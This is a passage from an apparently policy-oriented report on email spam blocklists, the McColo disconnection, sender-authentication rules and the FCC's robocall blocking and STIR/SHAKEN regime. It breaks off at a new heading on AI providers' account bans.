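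In June 1998, MAPS blocklisted the mail servers of Microsoft's MSN service for the second time because spammers were relaying mail through them. According to *RBL Update* (Vixie, 1998), the block lasted three and a half days, and Microsoft first responded by moving the servers to different addresses. Meanwhile, MSN customers who had never sent spam could not email anyone whose provider used the list. This was harsh on those customers, but it gave even a company of Microsoft's size a reason to act. Networks that let forged packets out face no comparable penalty, because other networks keep accepting their traffic.

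The pressure from a blocklist depends on the host having honest customers to lose. A host that earns most of its income from spammers can tolerate being listed, and may advertise that it ignores complaints.

### The legal room for blocking in the United States

A sender may sue a provider that refuses its mail. Congress removed much of that risk in 1996 with *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, usually called Section 230. Under subsection (c)(2), a provider or user of an online service is not liable for any action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that it itself considers obscene, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. A second clause, which doesn't mention good faith, covers anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material, a description that fits blocklists well.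 Telephone companies later received a similar safe harbour for blocking calls.

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which regulates commercial email, left this arrangement alone. It doesn't require providers to filter mail, and it states that nothing in it affects whether they may lawfully decline to transmit, route or store certain types of message. Complying with the act therefore gives a marketer no right to have mail delivered. The act also lets Internet providers sue spammers for up to $100 per message when the sender's details are false and up to $25 per message for other violations. Damages for those other violations are capped at $1 million, which a court may triple.

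Bulk mailers have challenged the safe harbour in court and mostly lost. Holomaxx, an email marketing company, sued Microsoft and Yahoo for blocking its messages and argued that legitimate mail could not be "otherwise objectionable". *Bulk Emailers (Mostly) Lose Three 47 USC 230(c)(2) Rulings* (2011), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge held the safe harbour could end such a case at the first stage. Early dismissal avoids the costly exchange of evidence, so it is worth more to a small mail operator than winning after a trial.

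Small operators would suffer most without Section 230 immunity. CircleID's *Spam filtering and social media moderation are the same thing* (2023) criticised Texas's 2021 social media law, which lets email providers block only illegal or commercial mail and requires those that block commercial mail to publish a contact for disputes. The article argued that complaints from spammers would overwhelm any provider smaller than Gmail. It said Section 230 should protect providers that block spam in good faith, and that none of the bills in Congress to change the section was likely to pass.

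The immunity is less certain than these early rulings suggest. In October 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent the committee's fundraising messages to spam folders before the midterm elections. The complaint relied on a North Carolina State University study which found that Gmail flagged about 68 per cent of Republican campaign mail and 8 per cent of Democratic mail, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. The researchers objected to the committee's reading of their study. The figures don't measure wrongful blocks, because they don't show how many recipients wanted the mail.

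The trial court first held that Section 230 barred the Republican National Committee's suit against Google, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. After the committee amended its complaint, the court took a much narrower view of the immunity but still dismissed the case, according to Goldman's *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*. In January 2026 the federal appeals court upheld the dismissal and ruled that Google is not a common carrier (a business, like an airline, that must serve everyone) under California law, Bloomberg Law reported in *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). The case took more than three years, which Google can afford better than a small operator can.

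### The McColo disconnection

Blocklists act on the computers that send mail. By 2008 most of these belonged to people who did not know they were sending spam. Criminals had infected the computers with malware and linked them into botnets, which they controlled from a few central servers. Many of those servers were at McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose operators were in Moscow. McColo's customers also included fake pharmacies and distributors of child sexual abuse images. Spamhaus wrote in *Another one bytes the dust* that it and others had warned about McColo for several years without result.

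On Monday 10 November 2008 Brian Krebs, a reporter at the *Washington Post*, presented evidence from security researchers to the companies that connected McColo to the Internet. Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now* reports that, according to Hurricane Electric's marketing director, the company looked into it and cut McColo's connections within the hour. Global Crossing, the other provider, also disconnected McColo. Both companies made the decision themselves, and by late Tuesday McColo was offline.

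Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, and spam fell immediately. Krebs's *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (2008) reports that the email-security firm IronPort measured a drop of roughly 66 per cent. Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60 per cent. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam across the companies whose mail it filtered, put the drop at 70 per cent.

Other reports of the drop in spam ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus attributed the low figures to operators that counted only the spam left after filtering by their blocklists, which already stopped most botnet mail. Clayton's data from the British provider fit this explanation, since mail refused because the sender was on a blocklist fell proportionately more than spam as a whole. The provider also rejected 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the cut-off, and about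 50,000 a day afterwards. Operators with the weakest filters probably gained most from McColo's removal.

Days after two large carriers cut McColo off, a single reseller that had apparently missed the news briefly put it back online. On Saturday 15 November, McColo bought a connection from the reseller, Giglinx, that ran over the network of the European carrier Telia. The botnets began sending spam again until Telia cancelled the connection a few hours later.

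The botnets' owners then moved. Four weeks after the disconnection, IronPort counted about 94.6 billion spam messages in a single day, a partial recovery, according to Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008). Google reported in *Spam data and trends* (2009) that the volume had returned to its earlier level by the second half of March 2009. If spam fell by two-thirds and then climbed steadily back over 18 weeks, the disconnection, which followed two phone calls from a journalist, prevented about six weeks' worth of ordinary spam.

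Later cut-offs had less effect on spam. After the hosting company 3FN lost its connection in 2009, spam recovered in under a month, and after Real Host went down it recovered in two days, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). After McColo was cut off, Google had suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets to avoid depending on one host again. Security companies then targeted the botnets themselves instead of the hosts, but this had no dramatic effect on the volume of spam either.

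Investigators said many of McColo's control servers had moved there from Intercage, another American host, also called Atrivo, which had gone offline a month or so before McColo. Spamhaus thought McColo's shutdown had probably derailed police investigations into its customers. Cutting off a host without involving the police can destroy evidence.

Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric earned money from McColo, while the spam reached mail servers worldwide. The two companies had little reason to investigate until a newspaper was about to name them. The Hurricane Electric executive's account suggests that the company had not looked. A legal duty to investigate complaints might have led them to cut McColo off years earlier, but it would not have prevented the move to Russian hosts that Spamhaus observed soon afterwards.

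### Who pays for the lists

A blocklist is easy to copy, so one good list can serve every mail operator. Suppose a list costs $1,000 a year to run and saves each of 5,000 operators $1 a year. Together they save five times what it costs, yet no single operator would pay for it. Hirshleifer called this kind of good "best-shot" because the amount available to everyone equals the largest single contribution. Free riding does no harm as long as somebody makes that contribution.

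Spamhaus made a spam blocklist and gave it away on the Internet without recording who used it. Large users can pay for a direct feed, but small ones query the public servers for free. Users leave Spamhaus to deal with the anger of the people it lists, some of whom have sued or attacked it.

David Linhardt ran e360 Insight, a marketing company in Wheeling, Illinois, that sent email for other businesses. After Spamhaus put e360 on its list of known spammers, Linhardt and the company sued Spamhaus in 2006 for defamation and for interfering with their contracts and prospective business. Spamhaus first objected that an Illinois court had no authority over a British organisation, then withdrew its answer and said it would no longer defend the case. The court entered a default judgment for e360 because nobody contested its claims. *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (Hamilton, 2011), the final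 appeal ruling, describes how the courts then reduced the damages in stages.

| Stage | Damages | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Default judgment, 2006 | $11,715,000 | Linhardt's own sworn estimate |
| Trial on damages, 2010 | $27,002 | One month's revenue from three customers, plus $1 for each of two other claims |
| Final appeal, 2011 | $3 | $1 for each of the three claims |

The first appeal, in 2007, upheld the default judgment but threw out the damages and an injunction against Spamhaus, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007). The case went back for a hearing on what e360 had lost. Linhardt's estimate of its losses rose to $135 million, then fell to $122 million just before the trial and $30 million in closing argument. The trial judge found him not credible. e360 had also missed deadlines, and the judge excluded all sixteen new witnesses it had named late. The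 appeals court then removed the remaining $27,000 in damages because it was revenue, and e360 had not shown how much of it was profit.

Spamhaus (2011) presented the result as a victory, and financially it was, but it had spent five years on the case. Goldman's *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000* pointed out that Spamhaus also had a viable Section 230 defence, which no court considered because of the procedural problems that began when Spamhaus stopped defending itself. The Internet providers that had blocked the email were not defendants, although Hamilton's opinion notes that Spamhaus itself had blocked none.

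Spamhaus has also faced technical attacks. *Multi Layer Approach to Defend DDoS Attacks Caused by Spam* (2010) mentions floods of junk traffic against its servers in 2003 and again in 2006, when the servers went out of service. The largest attack came in March 2013, after Spamhaus had listed CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company. Cloudflare, which helped to defend Spamhaus, reported traffic of about 300 gigabits per second at the peak, a record at the time. The attackers sent requests to open DNS servers with Spamhaus's address forged as the sender, so the replies flooded Spamhaus. The attack relied on networks that did not block forged packets.

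Mail operators can switch to another list when one fails, so an attack on a single list doesn't necessarily let all the spam through. But the threat of attacks and lawsuits probably discourages people from running a list at all, and it pressures those who do to leave aggressive hosts alone.

### Missed senders and wrongful listings

Blocklists do not catch every abusive sender. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) tested general-purpose lists of malicious addresses, which cover more than mail, against remote machines that a traffic-monitoring program had flagged for suspicious behaviour. The lists contained only some of these machines, and the study concluded that they were useful but not sufficient to protect a network. Clayton similarly found that blocklists contributed less to the provider's defences after McColo's disconnection, because the remaining spam came from senders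 they were worse at catching.

Wrongful listings are harder to count because the sender suffers the loss and the receiving operator may never hear of it. The e360 case didn't settle whether the company belonged on the list, because the court entered a default judgment without weighing evidence on that question. The MSN listing was accurate in that spam did come through those servers, but it also cut off many innocent people.

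Some of the worst errors come from neglected lists. Levine describes operators who closed a list by adding an entry for every address on the Internet, so that any mail server still consulting it would refuse all mail. Somebody else bought an abandoned list's expired domain name and set it to answer every lookup, with much the same effect. Levine therefore requires every list to contain the test address 127.0.0.2 but not 127.0.0.1, so that mail servers can check regularly that the list still works. *DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) gives advice on running a list responsibly, including making its criteria for listing easy to find. Following this advice is voluntary too, although a list with a bad reputation loses its users, who can drop it by deleting one line of settings.

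### Publishing hosts' spam volumes

Blocklists punish a host by cutting off its mail. A group of economists and computer scientists asked whether embarrassment alone would work. In *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security*, Tang, Linden and colleagues (2012) used existing data on outgoing spam to rank organisations and published the worst offenders on a website called SpamRankings. A later paper from the project, *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison*, reports that among 1,718 networks in eight countries, those subject to the rankings reduced their outgoing spam by about 16 per cent compared with the others. Networks were not assigned fully at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

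Organisations were less likely to cut their own spam when the worst offender in the rankings sent a great deal of it, presumably because they looked good by comparison.

A follow-up by He, Lee and colleagues (2016), *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, did randomly assign American organisations, either to receive private reports on their spam or to have the reports published as well. Publication significantly reduced spam from organisations that had been sending large amounts at the start. This is better evidence for public naming than the routing case, in which one network took more than nine years to close its gap. But a drop of 16 per cent is modest, and a company like McColo would not have cared about its place in a ranking.

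### The sender rules of the large mailbox providers

By the 2020s a few companies handled so much of the world's personal email that they could set terms for anyone sending mail to their users. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove where their mail comes from. Gmail's full rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal accounts. In May 2025 Microsoft began requiring similar proof for mail to its consumer addresses, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail.

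The proof relies on three standards. The sender's domain must publish a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF), each message must carry a cryptographic signature (DKIM), and the domain must publish a policy on how receivers should handle mail that fails these checks (DMARC). Google accepts a DMARC policy of taking no action on such mail. Google and Yahoo also require marketing mail to offer a one-click way to unsubscribe, and they expect senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Mail that breaks the rules may go to the spam folder or bounce.

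Like the signed route records in RPKI, these checks let the rightful owner of a name decide who may use it. They make it harder for a spammer to send mail under a bank's name, and they let a receiver judge a signed domain by its record of complaints. They don't prove that a sender is honest, because a spammer can register a new domain, sign every message correctly and buy another domain when the first one's reputation collapses.

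The technical standards had existed for about a decade or longer, but many senders had never adopted them. A small mail operator that refused unsigned mail would have lost messages its users wanted, and the users would have blamed the operator. A shop that sends a newsletter needs to reach its customers at Gmail and Yahoo, so it complies. Announcing the rules together also helped, because neither company looked like the only one whose mailboxes had stopped working. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by about 65 per cent.

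These are private rules, but for a bulk sender the penalty is as real as a fine. The companies can change the threshold whenever they like, and a sender who thinks a decision is unfair has little recourse beyond appealing to the company itself, particularly since the courts declined to treat Gmail as a common carrier. Small mail operators have no such power, but they benefit from the rules because a sender that signs its mail to satisfy Gmail will usually sign its mail to everyone else too.

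## Telephone call blocking, from permission to obligation

American telephone companies had less freedom to refuse suspicious calls than email operators had to refuse mail from listed addresses. The Communications Act of 1934 requires carriers, the companies that originate, relay or deliver calls, to provide service on reasonable request, and the FCC read this as a duty to complete calls. The FCC had generally found blocking unlawful and had allowed it only in "rare and limited circumstances", according to a Federal Register (2018) notice on its first blocking rules. The good-faith immunity for email filtering did not remove this duty.

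The duty protects people who live where calls are expensive to deliver, and the FCC has separate rules against dropping calls to rural areas. But the duty also helped scammers. Internet calling made it cheap to place huge numbers of robocalls, which are calls that a machine dials or that play a recorded voice. It also made it easy to spoof caller ID, which means displaying a number other than the caller's own. Spoofing is sometimes legitimate, as when a business shows its main number on every outgoing call. In 2009 Congress banned it only where the caller means to defraud or harm someone. The ban applied to callers, and carriers still had to connect their calls.

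### Permission to block

In 2016 carriers, handset makers and software companies formed a Robocall Strike Force and asked the FCC when they could lawfully block a call. FCC staff answered that a carrier may block calls that display a particular number if the holder of that number has asked for this. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, has numbers that only receive calls, so any call that appears to come from one of them is fake. A list of such numbers is called a do-not-originate list.

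In November 2017 the FCC made this a formal rule and added three kinds of number that no legitimate call should come from. Invalid numbers cannot be real phone numbers, for instance because they have too few digits or an area code that nobody uses. Unallocated numbers are valid but not assigned to any carrier. Unused numbers belong to a carrier that has not yet assigned them to a customer.

Blocking stayed optional, and a carrier that blocked calls outside these categories could still be liable for failing to complete them. The industry had suggested five tests for putting a number on the list, including proof that scammers were currently spoofing it. The FCC kept two, requiring that the number only receive calls and that its holder authorise the blocking. It worried that a longer analysis would discourage carriers from blocking.

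ZipDX, a conference-calling company, and others objected that robocallers would just spoof different numbers. The FCC answered that blocking the tax agency's numbers would still help, because those are among the numbers most likely to draw people into a scam. The objection was still sound, because the rule took away some convincing numbers but didn't cover calls that displayed a stranger's working number.

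To catch those calls, a carrier has to look at calling patterns. Its analytics software can flag a number that places a large burst of short calls, dials numbers in sequence or attracts many complaints. By 2019 many carriers offered this kind of blocking, but only to customers who signed up for it. One reason was that a sentence in a 2015 FCC ruling mentioned only opt-in programs, leaving carriers unsure whether other kinds were allowed.

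The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) removed that doubt. It allowed default blocking, in which carriers turn on analytics-based blocking for all customers, new and existing, and let them opt out. The FCC reasoned that inertia kept people from signing up and that persuading them was expensive, especially for small carriers. A carrier had to tell customers how the program chose which calls to block and that it might block calls they wanted. It also had to apply its analytics neutrally and not use them against a competitor's traffic.

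The FCC expected carriers to block unwanted calls voluntarily. A service call from a customer annoyed by robocalls can cost a carrier more than ten dollars, and unwanted calls take up network capacity. Blocking saves money and capacity for the carrier that delivers the calls, because its customers are the ones who receive them. Like a mail operator with a blocklist, that carrier benefits from blocking regardless of what other companies do.

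### How many carriers blocked

The largest mobile carriers responded to the ruling in different ways. AT&T announced a month later, in July 2019, that it would automatically add fraud blocking to new customers' lines and later to existing ones. T-Mobile offered free blocking of likely scams, but customers had to turn it on. Verizon had a free tool and charged about three dollars a month for a fuller version.

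The FCC ordered its staff to write two reports, due in June 2020 and June 2021, on what blocking tools carriers offered, what they charged, how many subscribers used them and how well they worked. It would consider a rule making blocking free if carriers were charging for it. By September 2026, seven years after the FCC allowed default blocking, there was still no official scorecard that customers could use to compare carriers. That month, the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) asked the public where to find reliable data on the share of calls each carrier blocks and how many of those blocks are mistakes.

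USTelecom, a trade association of carriers, told the FCC in 2023 that many carriers already blocked calls from numbers on do-not-originate lists. This general industry statement is the evidence for the practice. The FCC agreed with it but did not say how many carriers did so, and it thought too many customers still lacked the protection.

### The 2020 safe harbour

Only the customer accepts the risk of missed calls by staying in a blocking program, so a carrier that blocked a pharmacy's reminders by mistake could still face a complaint from the pharmacy. In July 2020 the FCC adopted two safe harbours. One protects a delivering carrier that blocks a call in error, provided it used reasonable analytics that took account of caller-ID authentication, which checks the displayed number. The other protects a carrier that refuses all calls from an upstream carrier (one nearer to the caller) that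 keeps passing on illegal traffic after a warning from the FCC.

As in the five-provider example, the new protection helped carriers that already wanted to stop robocalls, but carriers that sold service to robocallers lost nothing by ignoring it.

### Signing calls and tracing them

Congress had meanwhile passed the TRACED Act, which became law in December 2019. It told the FCC to make carriers adopt caller-ID authentication on their Internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The system goes by the name STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works:

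1. A customer places a call, and the originating carrier, which puts the call onto the public network, grades what it knows. Grade A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the displayed number. Grade B means that it knows the customer but not the right to the number. Grade C means that it can vouch for neither.
2. The carrier adds a digitally signed record to the message that sets up the call. The record contains the carrier's name, the displayed number and the grade.
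3. Any carriers in between pass the record along.
4. The delivering carrier checks the signature and can use the grade in deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

A carrier needs a certificate to sign calls, and an industry body, the STI-GA, decides who may have one. It reported removing and adding many authorised carriers during 2025 because of FCC enforcement and other orders (STI-GA, 2026).

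A signed call can still be fraudulent, as can the signed email that Google and Yahoo require. The credit-reporting company TransUnion told the FCC that 89.4 per cent of calls from the ten most prolific originators of robocalls carried an A grade. Some carriers probably give the grade without checking. A scammer can also obtain a number properly through a reseller, in which case an A grade may be accurate. Mondaq's *FCC proposes new numbering policies to combat illegal robocalls* reports that most of the FCC's robocall investigations have involved resold numbers.

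USTelecom's Industry Traceback Group traces suspect calls to their source without relying on the displayed number. It asks the carrier that delivered the call which company handed it over, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the carrier that let the caller onto the network. The signed record can shorten the search because it identifies the carrier that signed. Every carrier operating in the United States must answer its questions within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

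### Duties for originating and gateway carriers

Carriers that deliver calls can block only what their software recognises, and robocallers keep changing their numbers and calling patterns. So in December 2020 the FCC required originating carriers, through which calls enter the network, to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls. This includes a duty to know who those customers are ("know your customer"), but the FCC did not list the checks a carrier must make.

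The FCC also opened the Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2021. In it, carriers state publicly whether they sign their calls and, if not, what else they do to keep robocalls off their networks. A carrier may take calls directly from another carrier only if that company has a filing in the database. The duties then spread in stages:

| Date | Carriers affected | New duty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Most large carriers | Sign calls on Internet-based networks |
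| June 2022 | Small carriers without their own network facilities | Sign calls |
| 2022 | Gateway carriers, the first US companies to receive a call from abroad | File a plan in the database, sign unsigned calls, block from a do-not-originate list |
| June 2023 | Small carriers with their own facilities | Sign calls |
| 2023 | Remaining carriers in the middle of a call's path | File in the database; the first US carrier in the path must sign calls that arrive unsigned |

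Small carriers, those with 100,000 lines or fewer, originally had until June 2023. The FCC gave them this time because the equipment was expensive relative to their revenues, few suppliers sold it, and they served a small share of telephone users. It then found that small carriers without their own facilities were a likely source of illegal robocalls, and brought the deadline for those carriers forward by a year. A robocaller can send millions of calls to other companies' subscribers through a carrier that has hardly any of its own, so a carrier with few subscribers can still do a lot of harm, which the original deadline did not reflect.

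### The 2025 order

In May 2023 the FCC asked whether it should require all delivering carriers to offer their customers analytics-based blocking. In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), an order adopted that February, the FCC declined to do so for the time being. Carriers may therefore still choose whether to block calls based on analytics, eight years after the FCC first permitted blocking.

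The order instead required every US carrier in a call's path to block calls that appear to come from numbers on a reasonable do-not-originate list, as gateway carriers already had to. This blocking goes wrong less often than blocking based on analytics, which uses call patterns to identify calls that are probably illegal and is sometimes mistaken. A number that only receives calls should never appear as the source of one, so a law that forces carriers to block calls that appear to come from it puts few honest callers at risk.

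Each list must include government numbers that only receive calls, if the agency asks, and private ones that scammers have used to impersonate a company, if the company asks. A carrier may also add invalid, unallocated and unused numbers but need not add them all. Somos, a company that manages telephone-number data, wanted these categories to be compulsory and pointed out that about 70 per cent of ten-digit combinations should not be making calls. The FCC refused, because some older equipment can hold only a limited list and an unused number may go into service at any time. USTelecom had also reported that carriers already needed to troubleshoot some public safety calls to make sure they got through.

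The FCC was not very concerned about short lists because most calls cross several networks. If any carrier along the route has the number on its list, it blocks the call, which also benefits other carriers' customers. For a single call, do-not-originate blocking works like Hirshleifer's best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts. But robocallers can choose a route on which every carrier's list is short, which is a reason to set a minimum for the lists.

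USTelecom argued that a mandate was unnecessary because so many carriers already blocked. The Cloud Communications Alliance, which represents Internet calling companies, asked for the mandate to include a safe harbour from liability. The FCC refused this too, because it knew of no carrier that had faced liability for such blocking since 2017. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had not kept the remaining carriers from using the lists. Inertia and the small cost of maintaining a list are more likely explanations. The mandate took effect in December 2025, 90 days after the FCC announced that it had the necessary federal approval.

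### Carriers that earn money from robocalls

For some carriers, revenue is a stronger motive than inertia for not screening calls. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". The FCC agreed in its 2026 proposal that the pursuit of revenue deters some carriers from even the most basic checks on the companies that send them calls.

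These carriers seem to be few. ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 for 90 per cent. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, so the 25 were about one in 435. ZipDX campaigns for tougher enforcement and used its own sample of calls, but even several times as many carriers would be a small part of the industry. This is the weakest-link problem again, with holdouts that earn income from abuse.

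The carriers next in line could stop these calls but often do not. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, described how carriers kept taking scam robocalls originated by a company called SK Teleco after repeated tracebacks had shown them where the calls came from. Carriers next in line also earn money on traffic, and if one refuses a customer's calls, a competitor may accept them. Since 2023 every carrier has had to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that upstream carriers don't use it for a high volume of illegal traffic. But the rule did not specify the steps or define a high volume, so it was hard to prove that a carrier had broken it.

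Gateway carriers are in the same position with calls from abroad, where American regulators have little reach. In April 2026 the FCC proposed to fine the carrier Voxbeam Telecommunications for passing on calls from a foreign company that had no filing in the database.

Carriers with old equipment are milder free riders. They save the cost of an upgrade but don't necessarily earn anything from robocallers. STIR/SHAKEN works only on Internet-based networks, and the signed record can be lost when a call crosses an older switch. The TRACED Act gives these older networks an extension with no fixed end. *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary of submissions to the FCC by the software company TransNexus, reports complaints from eight parties that these older segments undermine the system. A carrier that has paid for authentication therefore gets less benefit when others have not upgraded.

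Companies may also claim exemptions that they do not qualify for. One exemption covered carriers that could not obtain the credentials needed to sign calls. FCC staff found 338 filings that claimed it, about 3.2 per cent of the database, and judged that none explained why it applied in the detail that the rules require. Most of the filers said that they did not control the network equipment, which is grounds for a different exemption. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to abolish the credentials exemption.

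### Removing a carrier from the network

Carriers may accept calls only from companies in the database, so removing a carrier from it effectively cuts that carrier off from American telephone users. Removal blocks the whole company, and because the FCC decides on it centrally, a downstream carrier need not fear that a competitor will take the business. The FCC can also order the companies directly downstream of a carrier to stop accepting its calls if the carrier ignores a warning about illegal traffic.

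In the Belthrough case, six months passed between the FCC's first notice and its order to block. Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that the FCC notified the company of suspected illegal calls in September 2025. The callers were impersonating Internet providers, banks and border protection services. Belthrough did not respond meaningfully and kept transmitting the calls. The FCC issued a first ruling in February 2026 and a final one in March, when it ordered the downstream carriers to block.

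Since January 2025 the FCC has removed more than 1,400 filings, according to its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). It removed most of them in August 2025, in batches of 185 and 1,203, because they lacked required information. Some earlier filers had uploaded unrelated documents, in one case a tax form, instead of a plan for stopping robocalls. Many of the removed companies may have been careless or defunct, so the number removed is a poor measure of how many robocallers lost their service. The FCC later reinstated 35 carriers provisionally and told them to correct their filings. A wrongful removal would affect all of a carrier's customers.

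In September 2026 the FCC cut off another 14 companies that had failed to correct their filings and gave all other carriers two days to start blocking them, according to an FCC press release (2026). On 13 November it did the same to eight carriers that had ignored several traceback requests. A carrier can ignore a voluntary request to stop carrying robocalls, but the FCC can cut it off for failing to answer traceback requests, without proving that it knew about the calls.

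The weak point is still that the operators of a removed carrier can resume under another name. The FCC suspects that some people prepare for this by entering dummy companies in the database in advance. It has asked whether new filers should have to provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company owes a fine. A bank would look into the company before issuing one, and each new name would cost money. An honest start-up would have to pay too, so the FCC also asked whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years.

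### Lawful callers and wrongful blocks

A bank's fraud alerts or a school's snow-closure notices look much like a robocall campaign, because both are bursts of short calls from one number. Banks, survey researchers and call-centre companies have complained for years that carriers block such calls by mistake. The blocked caller is usually another carrier's customer, so the carrier that blocked the call has little commercial reason to fix the mistake. That carrier may also be hard to identify. TCN, which provides calling software to businesses, told the FCC that it took 10 to 20 hours to diagnose a single erroneous block and report it to the right carrier.

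An organisation can want both more call blocking and more protection from it. The American Bankers Association supported making do-not-originate lists compulsory because scammers pose as banks, but it also wanted carriers to tell callers promptly when analytics had blocked a call.

The TRACED Act required the FCC to give callers "transparency and effective redress". Carriers that block calls must provide a point of contact for disputes and give a status update within 24 hours. They must not block a 911 call unless they know without doubt that it is unlawful, and they must make all reasonable efforts to let calls from emergency services through. Subscribers can ask for a list of the calls the carrier has blocked on their line.

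It took much longer to settle how callers would learn of a block. When a call fails, the network returns a numerical code to the caller's equipment. In December 2020 the FCC told carriers to use code 607 or 608 on Internet-based networks when they blocked a call based on analytics. USTelecom objected on technical grounds, and in 2021 the FCC temporarily allowed code 603 as well. Code 603 means "Decline", so a caller who received it could not tell whether a carrier had blocked the call or a person had rejected it.

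The 2025 order settled on a new version of code 603, called 603+. It replaces "Decline" with "Network Blocked", and carriers must use it to tell callers that analytics caused the block and how to dispute it. Code 608 could carry the same details, but only with an optional attachment that carriers weren't using. Callers' groups asked for the change within six months, and the FCC allowed twelve. The rule took effect on 25 March 2026, more than five years after the FCC had first required a notice. Callers may still receive a plain 603 if the call passes through older equipment, and carriers need not send any notice when they block a call because its number is on a do-not-originate list.

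Nobody has published a reliable rate of wrongful blocks across carriers. The FCC has asked whether its scorecard should include one, which would give delivering carriers a reason to avoid wrongful blocks. A carrier judged only by the number of illegal calls it stopped could improve its score by blocking more calls of every kind.

### Robocall volumes and losses

YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimates the number of robocalls in the United States from the calls its users receive. Its estimate fell from about 58.5 billion in 2019, before the TRACED Act's duties applied, to about 45.9 billion in 2020, then rose to about 55 billion in 2023, when nearly all the signing deadlines had passed. Telecompetitor reported that the estimate for October 2024 was almost 4.9 billion, 6.5 per cent more than a year earlier. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*, from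 November 2026, still put the number of illegal robocalls in the billions each month.

Reported losses to fraud by phone call have not fallen either, rising from about $436 million in 2020 to $850 million in 2023, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The median loss in 2023 was $1,480. These figures exclude unreported losses. PolicyRisk's *FCC Hands VoIP Providers Tools to Stomp Out Robocalls* (2026) cites an FCC estimate that illegal robocalls cost consumers about $10.5 billion a year.

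These figures show no lasting fall in robocalls, but the duties may still have had an effect. The largest drop came in 2020, before the signing deadline, when pandemic lockdowns closed many call centres. After that the FCC introduced a new duty almost every year, and their effects overlap. YouMail's total includes lawful calls such as payment reminders, so it can rise while scams decline. Reported losses may have risen because scams became more convincing or because more people reported them. Without the rules, both call volume and reported losses might have been higher.

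The staggered deadlines could in principle help to separate the effects, because small carriers had to start signing calls one or two years after large ones. A researcher could compare robocalls from the two groups before and after each date, but would need several years of traffic data for each carrier. Robocallers also tend to move to the carrier with the weakest checks, so a fall at the large carriers might only mean that the calls had moved to the small ones.

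### The rules at the end of 2026

American carriers must now block some calls and may choose to block others. Every carrier must block calls from numbers on a do-not-originate list, refuse calls from companies missing from the Robocall Mitigation Database, and answer tracebacks. Originating carriers must know their customers, and those with Internet-based networks must sign calls. Delivering carriers may choose to block calls by default using analytics, and are protected if they make a reasonable mistake.

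In October 2025 the FCC proposed that when a delivering carrier tells a customer that a call has an A grade, it must also show the caller's verified identity (Telecommunications Law Professionals, *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections*, 2025). In April 2026 the FCC asked which identity checks originating carriers should make on new and renewing customers.

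The FCC's May 2026 proposal went furthest. A company would have to collect and verify information about an upstream carrier's owners, finances and past investigations before accepting its traffic, then monitor the traffic and cut the carrier off if it was likely to be a source of illegal calls. The FCC would also drop the "high volume" condition, so the duty would cover all illegal calls. It argued that carriers can check each other more thoroughly than they can check customers, because there are about 11,000 carriers in the database, compared with 471 million retail telephone connections. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that carriers would also have to block unsigned calls on Internet-based networks at every point in the path. A carrier that failed to sign its calls could then no longer count on another carrier to take them.

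On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications companies from direct access to American telephone numbers, to prevent both scam calls and espionage (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Like the database, the bar denies a company something it needs to place calls.

The planned scorecard relies on customers instead. If people can see which carrier protects them best, carriers may compete on blocking without a mandate. But the FCC proposes to rate only carriers with retail customers, which excludes those that operate solely as wholesalers or gateways. Households don't choose their gateway carriers, so they can't switch away from one that blocks poorly.

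## Account bans and shared threat information among AI model providers

AI model providers have no equivalent of the Robocall Mitigation Database. Each provider writes its own terms of service, looks for customers who break them and decides whom to ban. A banned user can return with a new email address, and an organised group can open thousands of accounts.

### From a flag to a ban

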